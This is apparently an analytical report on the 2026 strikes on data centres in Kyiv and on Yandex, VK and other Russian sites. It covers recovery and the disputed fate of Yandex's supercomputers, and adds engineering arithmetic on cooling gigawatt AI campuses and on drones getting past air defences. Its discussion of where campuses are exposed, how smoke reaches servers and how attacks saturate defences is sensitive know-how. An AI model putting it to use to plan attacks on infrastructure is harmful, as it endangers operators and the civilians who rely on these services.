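Russia acknowledged the strikes, and its Defence Ministry said that the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. The ministry said it had hit two sites on 23 September, New-Telco and United DC. It alleged that New-Telco handled the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic and that United DC served the security agencies. Journalists could not verify either allegation, and Ukraine did not confirm that Russia had hit those sites. RTVI also reports, without naming a source, that Ukrainian data centres work with Maven, the American targeting software made by Palantir.

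Some military use is plausible, since armies also rent ordinary connections and servers. But as in the Gulf, the legal case depends on what each building was being used for at the time, and Russia published no evidence of this. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that on 27 September the ministry posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!" The post weakened the ministry's own argument, because the joke makes sense only if the people losing their internet are civilians.

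Oleksandr Fedienko, who chairs the parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said there was no evidence that the strikes had damaged military communications or the networks of state institutions. Ukraine has an interest in saying so, and the claim about state institutions needs qualifying. The online services of Ukraine's courts were unavailable for more than two hours on 23 September because of a failure at a backbone provider, a company that carries traffic between other networks, according to CircleID's *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv*.

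Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha replied that the data centres were civilian infrastructure and that Russia wanted to interrupt the flow of information, including missile and drone warnings. Olshansky doubted that Russia could realistically stop the alerts altogether. Sirens do not depend on the alert app. When the app later failed, the State Emergency Service explained that it sends signals to regional military administrations, which relay them to street loudspeakers, according to Focus. Phones can also receive emergency messages through a separate state system. People who lose their internet connection would still miss the air force's online messages about where missiles and drones are heading, which can help them judge how much time they have.

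Olshansky also predicted that Ukraine would retaliate against data centres in Moscow, and within weeks Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian ones.

### Underground, abroad and in the cloud

On 25 September President Volodymyr Zelensky and his senior commanders approved extra protection for data centres and other communications sites, but did not publish details. The government also set aside 518.3 million hryvnias, more than $10 million, for backup copies of state information systems, according to the news summary site H.ua. Copying government databases takes far less equipment than training a model. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, the same sum would cover the cost of less than half a megawatt of AI campus.

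Koretskyi said some systems should go underground, some into the cloud and some abroad, and a few in all three, according to Babel's *There are non-standard solutions*. Ukrainian law has allowed the state to keep its registers in foreign clouds since 2022. In October the digital minister, Oksana Ferchuk, said foreign clouds and existing underground data centres had kept government services running after the strikes, according to UA.News' *Data centers in Kyiv have been damaged*.

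The ministry is also working on a state data centre abroad with diplomatic status, modelled partly on the one Estonia uses in Luxembourg. By late October it had not chosen a country, according to Delo.ua. Infrastructure abroad is still at some risk. On the night of 23 September a fire damaged electrical equipment at a Polish ground station that helps carry Starlink satellite internet to Ukraine. Polish authorities suspected arson but had not established who was responsible.

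New underground capacity will take longer. The mobile operator Vodafone Ukraine announced a large underground data centre in June, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Vodafone mobile operator to build underground data center in Ukraine* (2026). In mid-November it was still preparing to build, according to Obozrevatel. The company expects the site to earn a Tier III certificate, which means staff can take any part of the power or cooling system offline for maintenance without shutting down the computers. The certificate does not measure resistance to explosives. Parkovy, which closed after the strikes, was the only data centre in the country with an official Tier III certificate, according to RTVI.

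Operators are moving data to other buildings and keeping the addresses secret. This can work for a few racks in an ordinary building, but a gigawatt campus is too large to hide. In June, Ukraine announced plans to build domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar (Lo Nostro and Marchandon, 2026, *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*). Storing copies of data abroad would not protect the chips this capacity would depend on.

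### Intact servers that nobody can reach

The hosting company ITLDC lost service at a Kyiv site at 11:10 on 23 September, after part of the infrastructure was switched off because of an attack nearby. By 13:00 staff at the data centre believed ITLDC's equipment was undamaged. Nearly nine hours later the company still could not say when service would return. The courts' outage is closer to a pure loss of connection, since the operator blamed the backbone provider in its notice and mentioned no damage to the courts' own servers.

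An AI campus could lose its connection to users in the same way. Its fibre runs to exchange points and carriers' buildings that may be many kilometres away and belong to other companies. Burying the data halls or surrounding them with air defences would not protect those buildings. Having several fibre routes helps only if they stay separate for their whole length, because two cables that leave a campus on opposite sides can fail together if they end in the same exchange building.

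A short outage may do little harm to a training run, but a campus that answers users' requests sits idle until its connection returns. Assuming, for illustration, that its computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt and lasts five years, each idle day wastes about $16 million per gigawatt. Still, repairing a cable or moving a connection to another exchange is far quicker than replacing destroyed chips. Crazy Network, which blamed its outage on a missile strike on a traffic exchange, fully restored access by the following day.

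## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and other Russian operators, October 2026

On 8 October 2026, Ukraine began to retaliate for the Kyiv strikes with a drone attack on a Yandex data centre. Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine, along with taxi, payment and cloud services that millions of people use. It also trains large AI models, and two of the struck sites housed its supercomputers. The October strikes are therefore the closest yet to an attack on an AI campus, though on a much smaller scale. The first site had a capacity of about 12 MW, roughly a seventieth of the IT power at Abilene.

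### Six sites in sixteen days

The Russian business newspaper Kommersant gives dates for the first five strikes, and capacities where known, in *Цели обработки данных* (2026). The date of the sixth comes from the Ukrainian site Racurs, which relied on Telegram channels that track air attacks.

| Operator and place | Date | Stated capacity | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yandex, Sasovo | Night of 7–8 October | About 12 MW | Fire; site stopped completely |
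| Yandex, Kaluga | 9 October | 63 MW | Several modules disabled; site partly stopped |
| Yandex, Vladimir | Night of 10–11 October | About 40 MW | Site stopped completely |
| Sberbank, Balakovo | 14 October | 82 MW when finished | Still under construction; bank said its services were normal |
| VK, Leningrad region | Night of 17–18 October | Not published | Transformers and a warehouse damaged; company said its services were normal |
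| Federal Tax Service, Gorodets | Night of 22–23 October | Not published | Extent of damage unknown |

Outlets disagree about some of these dates, partly because the drones came at night. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* puts the Kaluga strike before the Sasovo one. Yandex's cloud notices rule out that order, since they date the first trouble at Sasovo to about 1:31 a.m. on 8 October, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

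The Sasovo data centre shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies defence companies, so at first it was unclear which one Ukraine had aimed at. Strikes on two more Yandex sites in three days made it seem unlikely that the data centre had been hit by accident. President Zelensky also said that Russia kept hitting Ukrainian data centres and that "we are responding", as quoted in Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

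Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation does not make a civilian data centre a lawful target. Ukraine would have to show that each site contributed effectively to Russian military action, the same test that Iran and Russia failed to meet publicly. A RUSI researcher told Politico that the strikes probably violated humanitarian law, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*.

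The evidence about the last three sites is limited. After the Balakovo strike, customers of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, reported trouble with its online services, including the GigaChat AI assistant. But the building was not due for completion until early 2027, so the complaints may have had another cause. After the strike on VK, which owns the social network VKontakte, the internet monitoring group NetBlocks measured the company's network connectivity at 56% of its normal level, according to Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike VK data center in Russia’s Leningrad region* (2026). Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, said the site was seriously damaged, but VK has not confirmed this. The attack also damaged the local power grid, which could account for some of the lost connectivity.

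The tax service's online systems failed across Russia on 15 October, as the Ukrainian outlet Focus reported at the time. Drones reached the service's data centre a week later, so the strike cannot have caused the failure.

### How much capacity Yandex lost

Kommersant puts the loss at about 115 MW, the sum of the stated capacities of the three Yandex sites. This is probably too high. Kaluga accounts for more than half of the total, but only part of that site stopped, and it seems to have been unfinished. In October 2024 its grid connection allowed a maximum of 49 MW, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The other two sites, which stopped completely, had a combined capacity of about 52 MW. If Yandex had not enlarged the Kaluga connection since 2024, the loss was somewhere between 52 and 101 MW.

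Estimates of the share of national capacity vary for a similar reason. Kommersant's *В наших стойках выбыло* (2026) estimates the capacity of all Russian data centres, including corporate and state ones, at about 1.8 GW, of which 115 MW is a little over 6%. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) gives 11%. That implies a national total of only about 1 GW, which probably leaves out some kinds of data centre.

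Russia had little spare capacity to absorb even the lower loss. Analysts had estimated unmet demand at 150 to 200 MW before the attacks.

### Three weeks to bring the services back

The first strike shut down one of Yandex's cloud availability zones. Customers could move to another zone, but Yandex limited the creation of new servers and databases there. Amazon's customers had faced similar limits in the UAE. By the time the Vladimir data centre stopped, the failures had spread to more than 80 services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. They affected Yandex's payments, music, voice assistant and smart-home devices. Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon, supermarket chains and state news agencies also had trouble, because they or their suppliers rented computing from Yandex. Some arbitration courts postponed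 hearings.

Yandex had practised for the loss of one data centre, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, but it lost all or part of three in four days. A source familiar with its systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that Yandex could cope with losing one site, would have serious problems after losing two, and might be unable to keep its core services running after losing three.

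Yandex's consumer services, including search, maps, taxis and email, were recovering by 11 October, while its cloud platform stayed in what the company called emergency mode. The company gave priority to payments and transfers. Taxi drivers took some orders by phone and received the addresses by text message. By 15 October most of the cloud services that customers use to build AI applications were working again, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Access to all the key services returned only at the end of the month, as Vedomosti, another business newspaper, reported in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

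Most of this recovery came from moving work elsewhere. Yandex opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which it said normally takes months. The digital ministry helped it find backup sites, and three competitors agreed to take in its customers quickly. One of the three was VK's cloud business, and drones struck a VK data centre a week later. Because the recovery relied mostly on spare capacity in other companies' buildings, it is a poor guide to how fast a damaged data centre can be repaired. Little of that spare capacity remained in November, when about 90% of Russian cloud capacity was in use, according to Kommersant's sources, quoted in TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026).

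Russian companies could not use backup copies abroad as easily as Ukrainian ones had, because Russian policy requires them to keep data in the country. Some have since looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. On 2 November President Putin ordered commercial data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for Russian online services that the state wants to keep running in an emergency.

On 10 November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and could not restore the other 2.84%, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Tatar-inform's *«Яндекс» не может восстановить почти 3% данных клиентов Cloud после атак БПЛА* treats these as percentages of all data stored on the platform, while The Moscow Times treats them as percentages of the data the strikes affected, and it is unclear which is right. If Tatar-inform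 is right, the affected customers lost more than 2.84% of their data. Yandex now turns on backups automatically for new virtual servers.

Files on Yandex Disk, the company's storage service for individuals, did better because Yandex kept copies of each file at different sites. Engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and then reconstruct some damaged files from fragments. By 30 November they had restored access to 99.99% of the data and had confirmed no case in which every copy of a file was lost.

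### Were the supercomputers destroyed?

Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Yandex used them to train language models, among other work. All three were built with Nvidia A100 chips and went into service in 2020 and 2021. Together they scored 50.36 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) on Linpack, the standard speed test for supercomputers. In June 2026 they ranked 101st, 134th and 161st in the world. A Kommersant source said they made up 73% of the computing power of all Russian supercomputers. That share presumably counts only machines in the public ranking, and companies don't have to list their AI clusters there.

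After the first strike, Yandex would not say whether the machines had survived. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* judged from the size of the fire that they probably had not. T-invariant, a Russian opposition outlet, first reported that the attacks might have put all three machines out of action, and later that all three had stopped indefinitely. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), T-invariant's later account was that the data centres' cooling systems had drawn soot from the fires into the server racks and caused widespread short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year.

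On 26 October Yandex said that the supercomputers were undamaged, and that it had removed them from the old sites and was installing them at new ones, where they would continue training language models. CNews noted in *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026) that Yandex gave no date for restarting them.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they disagree only about damage. T-invariant was almost certainly right that the machines had stopped, since a supercomputer without power, or in pieces on a lorry, cannot run even if every chip works. Yandex has better information about the damage because its engineers dismantled the machines and could inspect them. But it also has reasons to play down any loss, because it has customers to keep and had already withdrawn its financial forecasts for the year, which its investors had seen. T-invariant had no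 such interest, but the specialists it quotes speak in general terms about how hard such systems are to restore, and the published summaries give no sign that any of them had seen the racks.

The data recovery gives Yandex's account some indirect support. Engineers could read most of the drives, so fire and soot had not ruined everything in the affected buildings, but the supercomputers may have stood in different halls from the drives. The return of the AI services by 15 October is even weaker evidence, because Yandex has other servers for them. Valery Stromov, who heads its voice-assistant business, told Forbes that servers that answer users' requests by day train models at night.

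It is therefore more likely than not that most of the supercomputer hardware survived. Nobody outside the company has published evidence of its condition, and hardware described as "undamaged" could still include some failed chips. Vedomosti's account of Yandex's public broadcast on 2 December covers the cloud, storage, payments and taxis but does not mention the supercomputers. Evidence that they were running again, or a large write-off in Yandex's accounts, would help show whether the hardware survived.

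The Council on Foreign Relations article expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the international AI race because Russia was already years behind, so even a total loss would have changed little globally. Owners of AI campuses elsewhere can learn more from Yandex's ability to move the machines. They are three independent systems, so each can restart on its own in any suitable hall. The chips of a gigawatt campus that share a single network would have to move together to a new site.

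### How outside-air cooling can spread smoke

The soot story is technically plausible, whether or not it is true of these racks. In the simplest form of free cooling, large fans pull outside air through filters, push it through the servers and blow it out again. This uses very little electricity because there is no refrigeration. In a June announcement published by CNews, Yandex said its data centres cooled this way used only about 10% more power than the computers themselves.

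The price is an enormous flow of air. The volume needed each second is the heat divided by the density of the air, its heat capacity and the rise in its temperature:

airflow = heat ÷ (density × heat capacity × temperature rise)

Removing one megawatt of heat takes about 70 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 12 °C. A 12 MW site would need more than 800, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every three seconds. If a fire breaks out next to the intakes or on the roof above them, the fans draw in smoke at the same rate.

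Filters offer limited protection against smoke because operators choose them to stop dust and pollen, and many smoke particles are small enough to pass through. Finer filters catch more but clog quickly in thick smoke, which cuts the airflow and overheats the servers. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so a layer of it can short-circuit neighbouring contacts, especially in damp air. Burning cable insulation can also give off hydrogen chloride, which forms an acid with moisture and corrodes copper. The corrosion can continue after the fire is out, so a server that starts normally the next day may fail weeks later.

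An operator who detects smoke can close the intakes and recirculate the air inside, but heat then builds up and the servers must shut down within minutes. That is usually still the better choice, because soot does much less harm to unpowered equipment, and technicians can often clean it off. At Sasovo, Yandex reported power problems from the start. If the fans lost power early, they would have stopped drawing in smoke, which might be one reason equipment survived. Yandex has not said when the fans stopped.

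Other designs keep outside air away from the computers. Some pass the heat through a metal exchanger with outside air on one side and the hall's own air on the other. The newest AI campuses carry most of their heat out in sealed water pipes, so their halls need far less air, and that air can be recirculated indoors. Smoke from a burning generator yard would be less dangerous to them than to a hall cooled with outside air, though a fire inside the hall would still contaminate it. Halls with liquid cooling may still use outside air. Yandex has added liquid-cooled racks to its existing free-cooled halls, but the racks' radiators release their heat into the hall, so those halls still depend on air from outside.

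### Repair times and replacement costs

The most detailed estimates come from Roman Chustuzian, an investment director at the Russian firm Kama Flow, who spoke to Kommersant. His figures are for the industry in general and are not based on an inspection of Yandex's sites.

| What was destroyed | Time to replace it |
|---|---|
| Power and cooling plant | 2 to 6 months |
| The building | About 18 months |
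| Supercomputers, under sanctions | Up to 2 years |

An owner can order chips while builders are at work, so the total time depends on the slowest item. The site could be running again within half a year if the hall and its computers survive, but if the chips are gone, rebuilding the hall quickly saves almost no time under sanctions. A separate Kommersant source also said replacement equipment would take up to six months to arrive, and a representative of the electronics maker Fplus called it "utopia" to expect a large order before the end of the year. Given these delays, Yandex's decision to move its supercomputers makes sense, since it avoids the wait for both the plant and the chips.

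Chustuzian estimates that a modern data centre of about 20 MW costs 12 billion roubles without servers, or 0.6 billion per megawatt. He puts the cost of power, cooling and other engineering systems for a site the size of Vladimir at 20 to 35 billion roubles. At those rates, replacing everything except the computers at all three Yandex sites would cost roughly 60 to 100 billion roubles. The actual cost should be lower, since much of the Kaluga site kept working.

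The estimates for the supercomputers are much harder to believe. A Kommersant source said that restoring them would cost several hundred billion roubles, or billions of dollars. But Vedomosti reported in 2021 that Sergei Abramov, a supercomputing specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, had estimated the price of Chervonenkis, the largest of the three, at $7 million to $10 million. At the same price per unit of speed, all three would have cost about $16 million to $23 million. Another of Kommersant's interviewees said that the average price of a server in Russia has since risen four- or fivefold. That brings the total to around $100 million at most, still a small fraction of the source's figure. Abramov's estimate may have been too low, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. The source may have been thinking of a large modern AI cluster instead of three machines with five-year-old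 chips.

The trade publication ComNews calculated that a full day without Yandex would cost about 4 billion roubles in lost business, though most of the outages were partial. After the attacks, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that releases it from liability for drone strikes, so customers who lose income or data may have to bear the loss themselves. Other operators have started to buy protective equipment, and in October the digital ministry sent guidelines on physical protection to the industry.

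### 479 drones shot down, and one data centre stopped

On the night the Vladimir data centre stopped operating, Russia's Defence Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 Ukrainian drones over 16 regions, Crimea and the Black Sea. A week later, on the night of the VK strike, it claimed 1,015, according to Cybernews' *Ukrainian drones hit VK data center and Ozon warehouse near St. Petersburg*. Nobody has verified either number. Even if both are exact, they don't rule out serious damage, because the ministry did not say how many drones got through. If 479 was 95% of the first night's total, about 25 got through, compared with about five if it was 99%.

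A simple model shows why a good defence can still fail. Suppose the defence stops each drone with probability p, independently of the others, and n drones attack. Then:

average number that get through = n × (1 − p)

chance that none gets through = pⁿ

If p, the chance of stopping each drone, is 95%, an average of one drone in an attack of 20 gets through, and there is a 36% chance that none does. In an attack of 100, an average of five get through, and the chance that none does is 0.6%.

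| Drones attacking | Average through at 95% | Chance of none at 95% | Average through at 99% | Chance of none at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 1 | 37% |

Raising the share of drones stopped from 95% to 99% cuts the average number that get through by a factor of five, but in an attack by 100 drones, at least one would still probably get through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, the defence would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. The owner of an ordinary warehouse or refinery may be able to accept one hit in a hundred, but the owner of a building with billions of dollars of chips inside has much more to lose.

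The table assumes that the defence never runs out of interceptors. If it has 60, uses one on each drone and stops 95% of the drones it fires at, an average of 43 out of 100 drones get through, made up of three of the first 60 and all of the remaining 40. Ten extra drones add an average of half a hit while the interceptors last, but ten hits once they run out. If the defence needs two interceptors per drone to reach 95%, they cover 30 drones, and the average rises to 71.5.

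Real defences do not run out so neatly. Guns have more ammunition than missile launchers, and a radio jammer can keep working as long as it has power. But crews have to reload, and Russia has far more sites than air-defence batteries. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia did not have enough air defence to cover such a big country. Russia's October claims suggest its defences are under strain. It says it shot down 479 drones on the Vladimir night, 1,015 on the VK night and 443 on the night of the tax-service strike, a total of more than 1,900 on three nights in less than two weeks.

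The model's weakest point is its assumption that drones succeed or fail independently. Drones that fly the same route meet the same radar, crew and weather, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A defence that stops every drone on nine nights out of ten, but only half on the tenth because its radar is down, still stops 95% on average. If 20 drones come each night, an average of one still gets through. But the chance of a clean night is about 90%, compared with 36% in the table, and on the bad night ten drones get through. For a data centre with fire crews and backup plant that can cope with one hit, the rare bad night may be a greater danger than more frequent single hits.

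The national totals are also a poor guide to what happened in Vladimir, because most of the 479 drones were heading elsewhere and some may have been decoys without explosives. Neither side has published how many drones Ukraine aimed at the data centre or how many arrived, so the share that got through cannot be calculated. The drones that arrive also differ in how much damage they do, since one may hit an empty car park while another cuts the power to a whole site by hitting equipment outside the fence. That night's strikes also damaged electrical substations and blacked out parts of the city, and Yandex has not said how much of its stoppage was due to the loss of power.

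Drones can still cause damage after air defences destroy them. The governor of the Leningrad region said that defenders destroyed more than 140 drones there on the night of the VK strike, and that falling debris damaged homes, power lines and an oil terminal, according to CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026).

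## How a gigawatt campus in Texas gets rid of its heat

A layer of rock over the servers would stop many of the drones that got through in Russia, but the owner would still have to move the servers' heat out of the ground and into the air or a body of water.

The developer Crusoe built the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each of its eight buildings at 103 MW. Oracle said on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of them. The increase in November is Epoch AI's estimate for the last two, based on the pace of construction.

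In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI compares six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling and other overheads. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settles on 147 MW, or about 1.2 GW for the campus. Crusoe is also putting up two buildings for Microsoft next door, which would bring the whole site to 2.1 GW, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

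The campus has to get rid of all this power as heat, including the share that never reaches the chips. The US Department of the Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) states that all the electricity a bunker consumes becomes waste heat inside it, except for the signals that leave through cables. The same is true of a data centre in Texas, because chips do no mechanical work that could carry the energy elsewhere.

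### From the chip to the Texas air

The easiest way to understand a cooling system is to "follow the heat" (Masanet, 2026, *Estimating data center water use*). Heat passes from the chips into metal plates attached to them, called cold plates, and liquid in the plates' narrow channels carries it out of the rack in a sealed loop.

This liquid has to stay very clean, so it never mixes with the water in the rest of the building. The two flow on opposite sides of thin metal walls in a heat exchanger, and only the heat crosses. A second sealed loop then carries the heat outdoors.

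At Abilene, the heat goes to air-cooled chillers, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). A chiller works like a refrigerator: a refrigerant absorbs heat from the water and evaporates, a compressor squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outside air, and fans blow air across it to carry the heat away. Chillers are necessary because heat on its own flows only from hot to cold. If the servers need water at 25 °C and the afternoon is 40 °C, no radiator can cool the water enough. The electricity that runs the compressor also becomes heat, which the same fans must remove.

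A dry cooler is the radiator and fans without the compressor. It uses much less power, but the liquid always comes out a few degrees warmer than the outside air.

Abilene's halls combine liquid and air cooling, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*. In liquid-cooled servers of this generation, cold plates cool the main processors and fans cool the smaller components, whose heat takes a longer route out.

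Bad weather in the winter of 2025–26 disrupted liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Epoch AI estimates that only two buildings were fully operational at the time, so the others that went offline were presumably still in testing. Tom's Hardware mentions no damage to the chips.

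### The arithmetic for one gigawatt

The formula for airflow in free cooling is one form of a general equation that works for water as well:

Q = ṁcΔT

Q is the heat to remove each second, in watts, which is a billion for one gigawatt. ṁ is the mass of air or water that flows past each second, c is its specific heat capacity (the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree), and ΔT is its temperature rise.

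Air has a heat capacity of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree. If the air warms by 15 °C, removing a gigawatt of heat takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,005 × 15), or about 66,000 kilograms of air a second. At a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, that is 55,000 cubic metres a second. A shaft carrying that air at 10 metres a second would need an opening of 5,500 square metres, about three-quarters of a football pitch. The warm air would need a separate exit at least as large.

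Water holds about four times as much heat per kilogram as air and is hundreds of times denser. If the water warms by 10 °C, a flow of 24 cubic metres a second is enough to carry away a gigawatt of heat.

Evaporating water absorbs far more energy than warming it, about 2.4 million joules per kilogram. A gigawatt of heat would evaporate 417 kilograms of water a second, or 36,000 cubic metres a day. The Army manual's rule of thumb, 55 cubic feet per megawatt-hour, gives 37,000. Both figures assume that evaporation removes all the heat, but in cool weather the air takes some of it directly and the towers use less water.

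| Heat to remove | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, warmed by 15 °C | 550 m³/s | 5,500 m³/s | 55,000 m³/s |
| Shaft area in each direction, at 10 m/s | 55 m² | 550 m² | 5,500 m² |
| Water, warmed by 10 °C | 0.24 m³/s | 2.4 m³/s | 24 m³/s |
| Width of one water pipe, at 2 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.2 m | 3.9 m |
| Water lost if evaporation does all the work | 360 m³/day | 3,600 m³/day | 36,000 m³/day |

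At full load, Abilene needs nearly a fifth more than the figure in the last column. Summer heat and an altitude of about 500 metres also make the air there thinner, so the fans have to move over a tenth more of it by volume for the same cooling.

### Water, electricity and equipment outdoors

Designers can save water, electricity or outdoor space, but rarely all three. The water figures in this table come from *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026), except Abilene's, which come from Crusoe. The daily totals assume a constant IT load of 1 GW.

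| Method | Water used on site | Electricity for cooling | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside air through the halls, with water spray in hot weather | 0.56 litres per kWh, or 13,000 m³ a day | Low | Large air openings; smoke can reach the servers |
| Closed loop with air-cooled chillers, as at Abilene | Almost none after the first fill | High, above all in summer | A large area of chillers and fans |
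| Closed loop with dry coolers and some water spray | 0.15 litres per kWh, or 3,600 m³ a day | Low in cool weather, higher in summer | A large area of coolers and fans |
| Liquid cooling with evaporative towers | 1.76 litres per kWh, or 42,000 m³ a day | Lowest on hot days | Fewer, more compact towers, plus the water supply |

The evaporative figure is higher than the 36,000 cubic metres calculated above because towers must also drain some water to remove the minerals that evaporation leaves behind, and because chillers add heat of their own.

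Filling Abilene's loops took a million gallons per building, or about 30,000 cubic metres for the campus. Evaporative towers at a gigawatt site could use more than that in a day. Maintenance top-ups take about 12,600 gallons per building each year. Crusoe says operators rarely use this kind of system at such a scale because it costs more to own and maintain.

A closed-loop system can still use water, though, because the coolant can stay sealed in its pipes while water sprays over them and evaporates. Meta (2026) says its campus at Lebanon, Indiana, will have a closed loop and use no water for most of the year. But *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) puts the campus's needs at full size at eight million gallons a day, an amount Abilene needed only once. Both can be true if the daily figure is for the hottest days.

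Those days also determine how many chips a site can run, since its power supply has to cover the worst hour of the year. According to *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026), adding evaporation to dry cooling can cut the ratio of total power to IT power in that hour by roughly 10 to 30 per cent. At a campus with Abilene's total power, a 10 per cent cut would leave room for about 90 MW more computing. Over a whole year the advantage can disappear. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated both methods with a range of coolant temperatures in 19 climate zones, and dry cooling had the lower ratio in about three-quarters of the combinations. They assumed the evaporative system's spray pumps ran continuously, which puts that system at a disadvantage in mild weather.

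Evaporative towers are less exposed than radiators because they are smaller. According to the Army manual, they need about half the airflow. But they fail if the water runs out, whereas a dry cooler needs only power and air. Outside-air cooling is the hardest to protect, since its openings lead straight into the halls, and it does not suit the densest AI racks. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres, which show no obvious cooling fans from above, can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, but it expects this design to become less practical as racks get denser.

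### What burial would leave on the surface

Ordinary engineering could remove the heat from a gigawatt of buried servers. The heat would go up in water pipes, because water carries about 2,300 times as much heat as the same volume of air. One pipe just under four metres wide could bring the warm water up, and another could take the cooled water back down. Each 100 metres of depth adds about ten atmospheres of pressure at the bottom, so engineers would put an extra heat exchanger there to protect the thinner pipes around the racks.

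An underground campus would still have to release its heat at the surface. The rock cannot absorb it for long, because cavern walls take in less heat as they warm. Stored water also helps only temporarily, as one hour's heat from a gigawatt campus would warm 43,000 cubic metres by 20 °C. Military bunkers use such reservoirs when they have to be sealed off. According to the Army manual, even a deeply buried site would send its heat to an unprotected cooling tower on the surface in peacetime.

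The servers can therefore go under rock, but the coolers, or the intakes and outlets for natural water, must be open to the outside, and most of them are still visible to satellites.

Burial would still protect the computing hardware, which is about two-thirds of the investment. If an attack wrecked only the power and cooling plant, replacing it would take two to six months by the Russian estimate. At about $16 million a day for each idle gigawatt, that would waste roughly $1 billion to $3 billion. An owner might well prefer that to losing the chips. Customers would notice little difference at first, since the campus would be out of service either way.

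### Shafts, spares and the sea

An owner could also put the coolers underground and bring air to them through protected shafts. This is realistic at 10 MW, which needs one intake shaft and one exhaust shaft, each about 8.5 metres wide. A 100 MW site would need seven of each, all ten metres wide, and a 1 GW site would need about 70 of each. Evaporative coolers would need roughly half as many shafts but would also need water.

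Blast protection makes the air harder to move. According to the Army manual, fans become the main extra load once the resistance exceeds about five inches of water (roughly 1,250 pascals). Pushing 55,000 cubic metres a second against that resistance takes 69 MW before fan losses, or nearly 100 MW with fans that are 70 per cent efficient. Faster air would allow narrower shafts, but resistance rises with roughly the square of the speed. The intakes must also be far enough from the exhausts that they do not draw in the hot air. Shafts could considerably reduce the exposed area of a gigawatt campus, but about 140 openings would still need to be defended.

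Spare coolers are a more practical remedy, and a large campus needs proportionally fewer of them to withstand the same attack. Suppose each cooler handles 2 MW and a hit destroys three neighbouring ones. A 10 MW site has five coolers and loses 60 per cent of its cooling. A 100 MW site loses 6 per cent, and a 1 GW campus 0.6 per cent. The small site can afford a complete second set elsewhere, which for the largest would mean another 500 machines. But with only 10 per cent extra, the largest could take 16 such hits and still have enough cooling for full load.

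Spare coolers also save electricity on ordinary days. A fan's power changes with roughly the cube of its speed, as *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) explains, so 25 per cent more coolers with fans at 80 per cent speed can move the same amount of air using 36 per cent less power. Spreading the coolers out is more expensive, because each group needs its own pipes, pumps and electrical supply to keep one hit from stopping several groups. Valves help contain the damage. Bakane and Chan (2026), in *Water stewardship at our data centers*, say that staff can close off, drain and repair sections of Crusoe's systems separately, usually losing about 5,000 gallons. That arrangement is meant for maintenance, and an attack could damage many sections at once.

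Using a natural body of water would remove the need for most of the coolers. Coastal power stations have cooled with seawater for decades, and a planned 1.2 GW campus at Sines, in Portugal, will take over part of an old coal plant's system. ITdaily's *Sea cooling in a closed circuit* gives a planned flow of 25 cubic metres a second but does not make clear whether this is for one building or all six. It must be for the whole campus, because that much water, warmed by the stated 10 to 15 °C, would carry away 1.0 to 1.5 GW. ITPro's *Inside the Sines DC, possibly the coolest data center in the world* gives a flow of about 17 cubic metres a second. At that rate, the water would have to warm by nearly 18 °C unless other equipment removed some of the heat.

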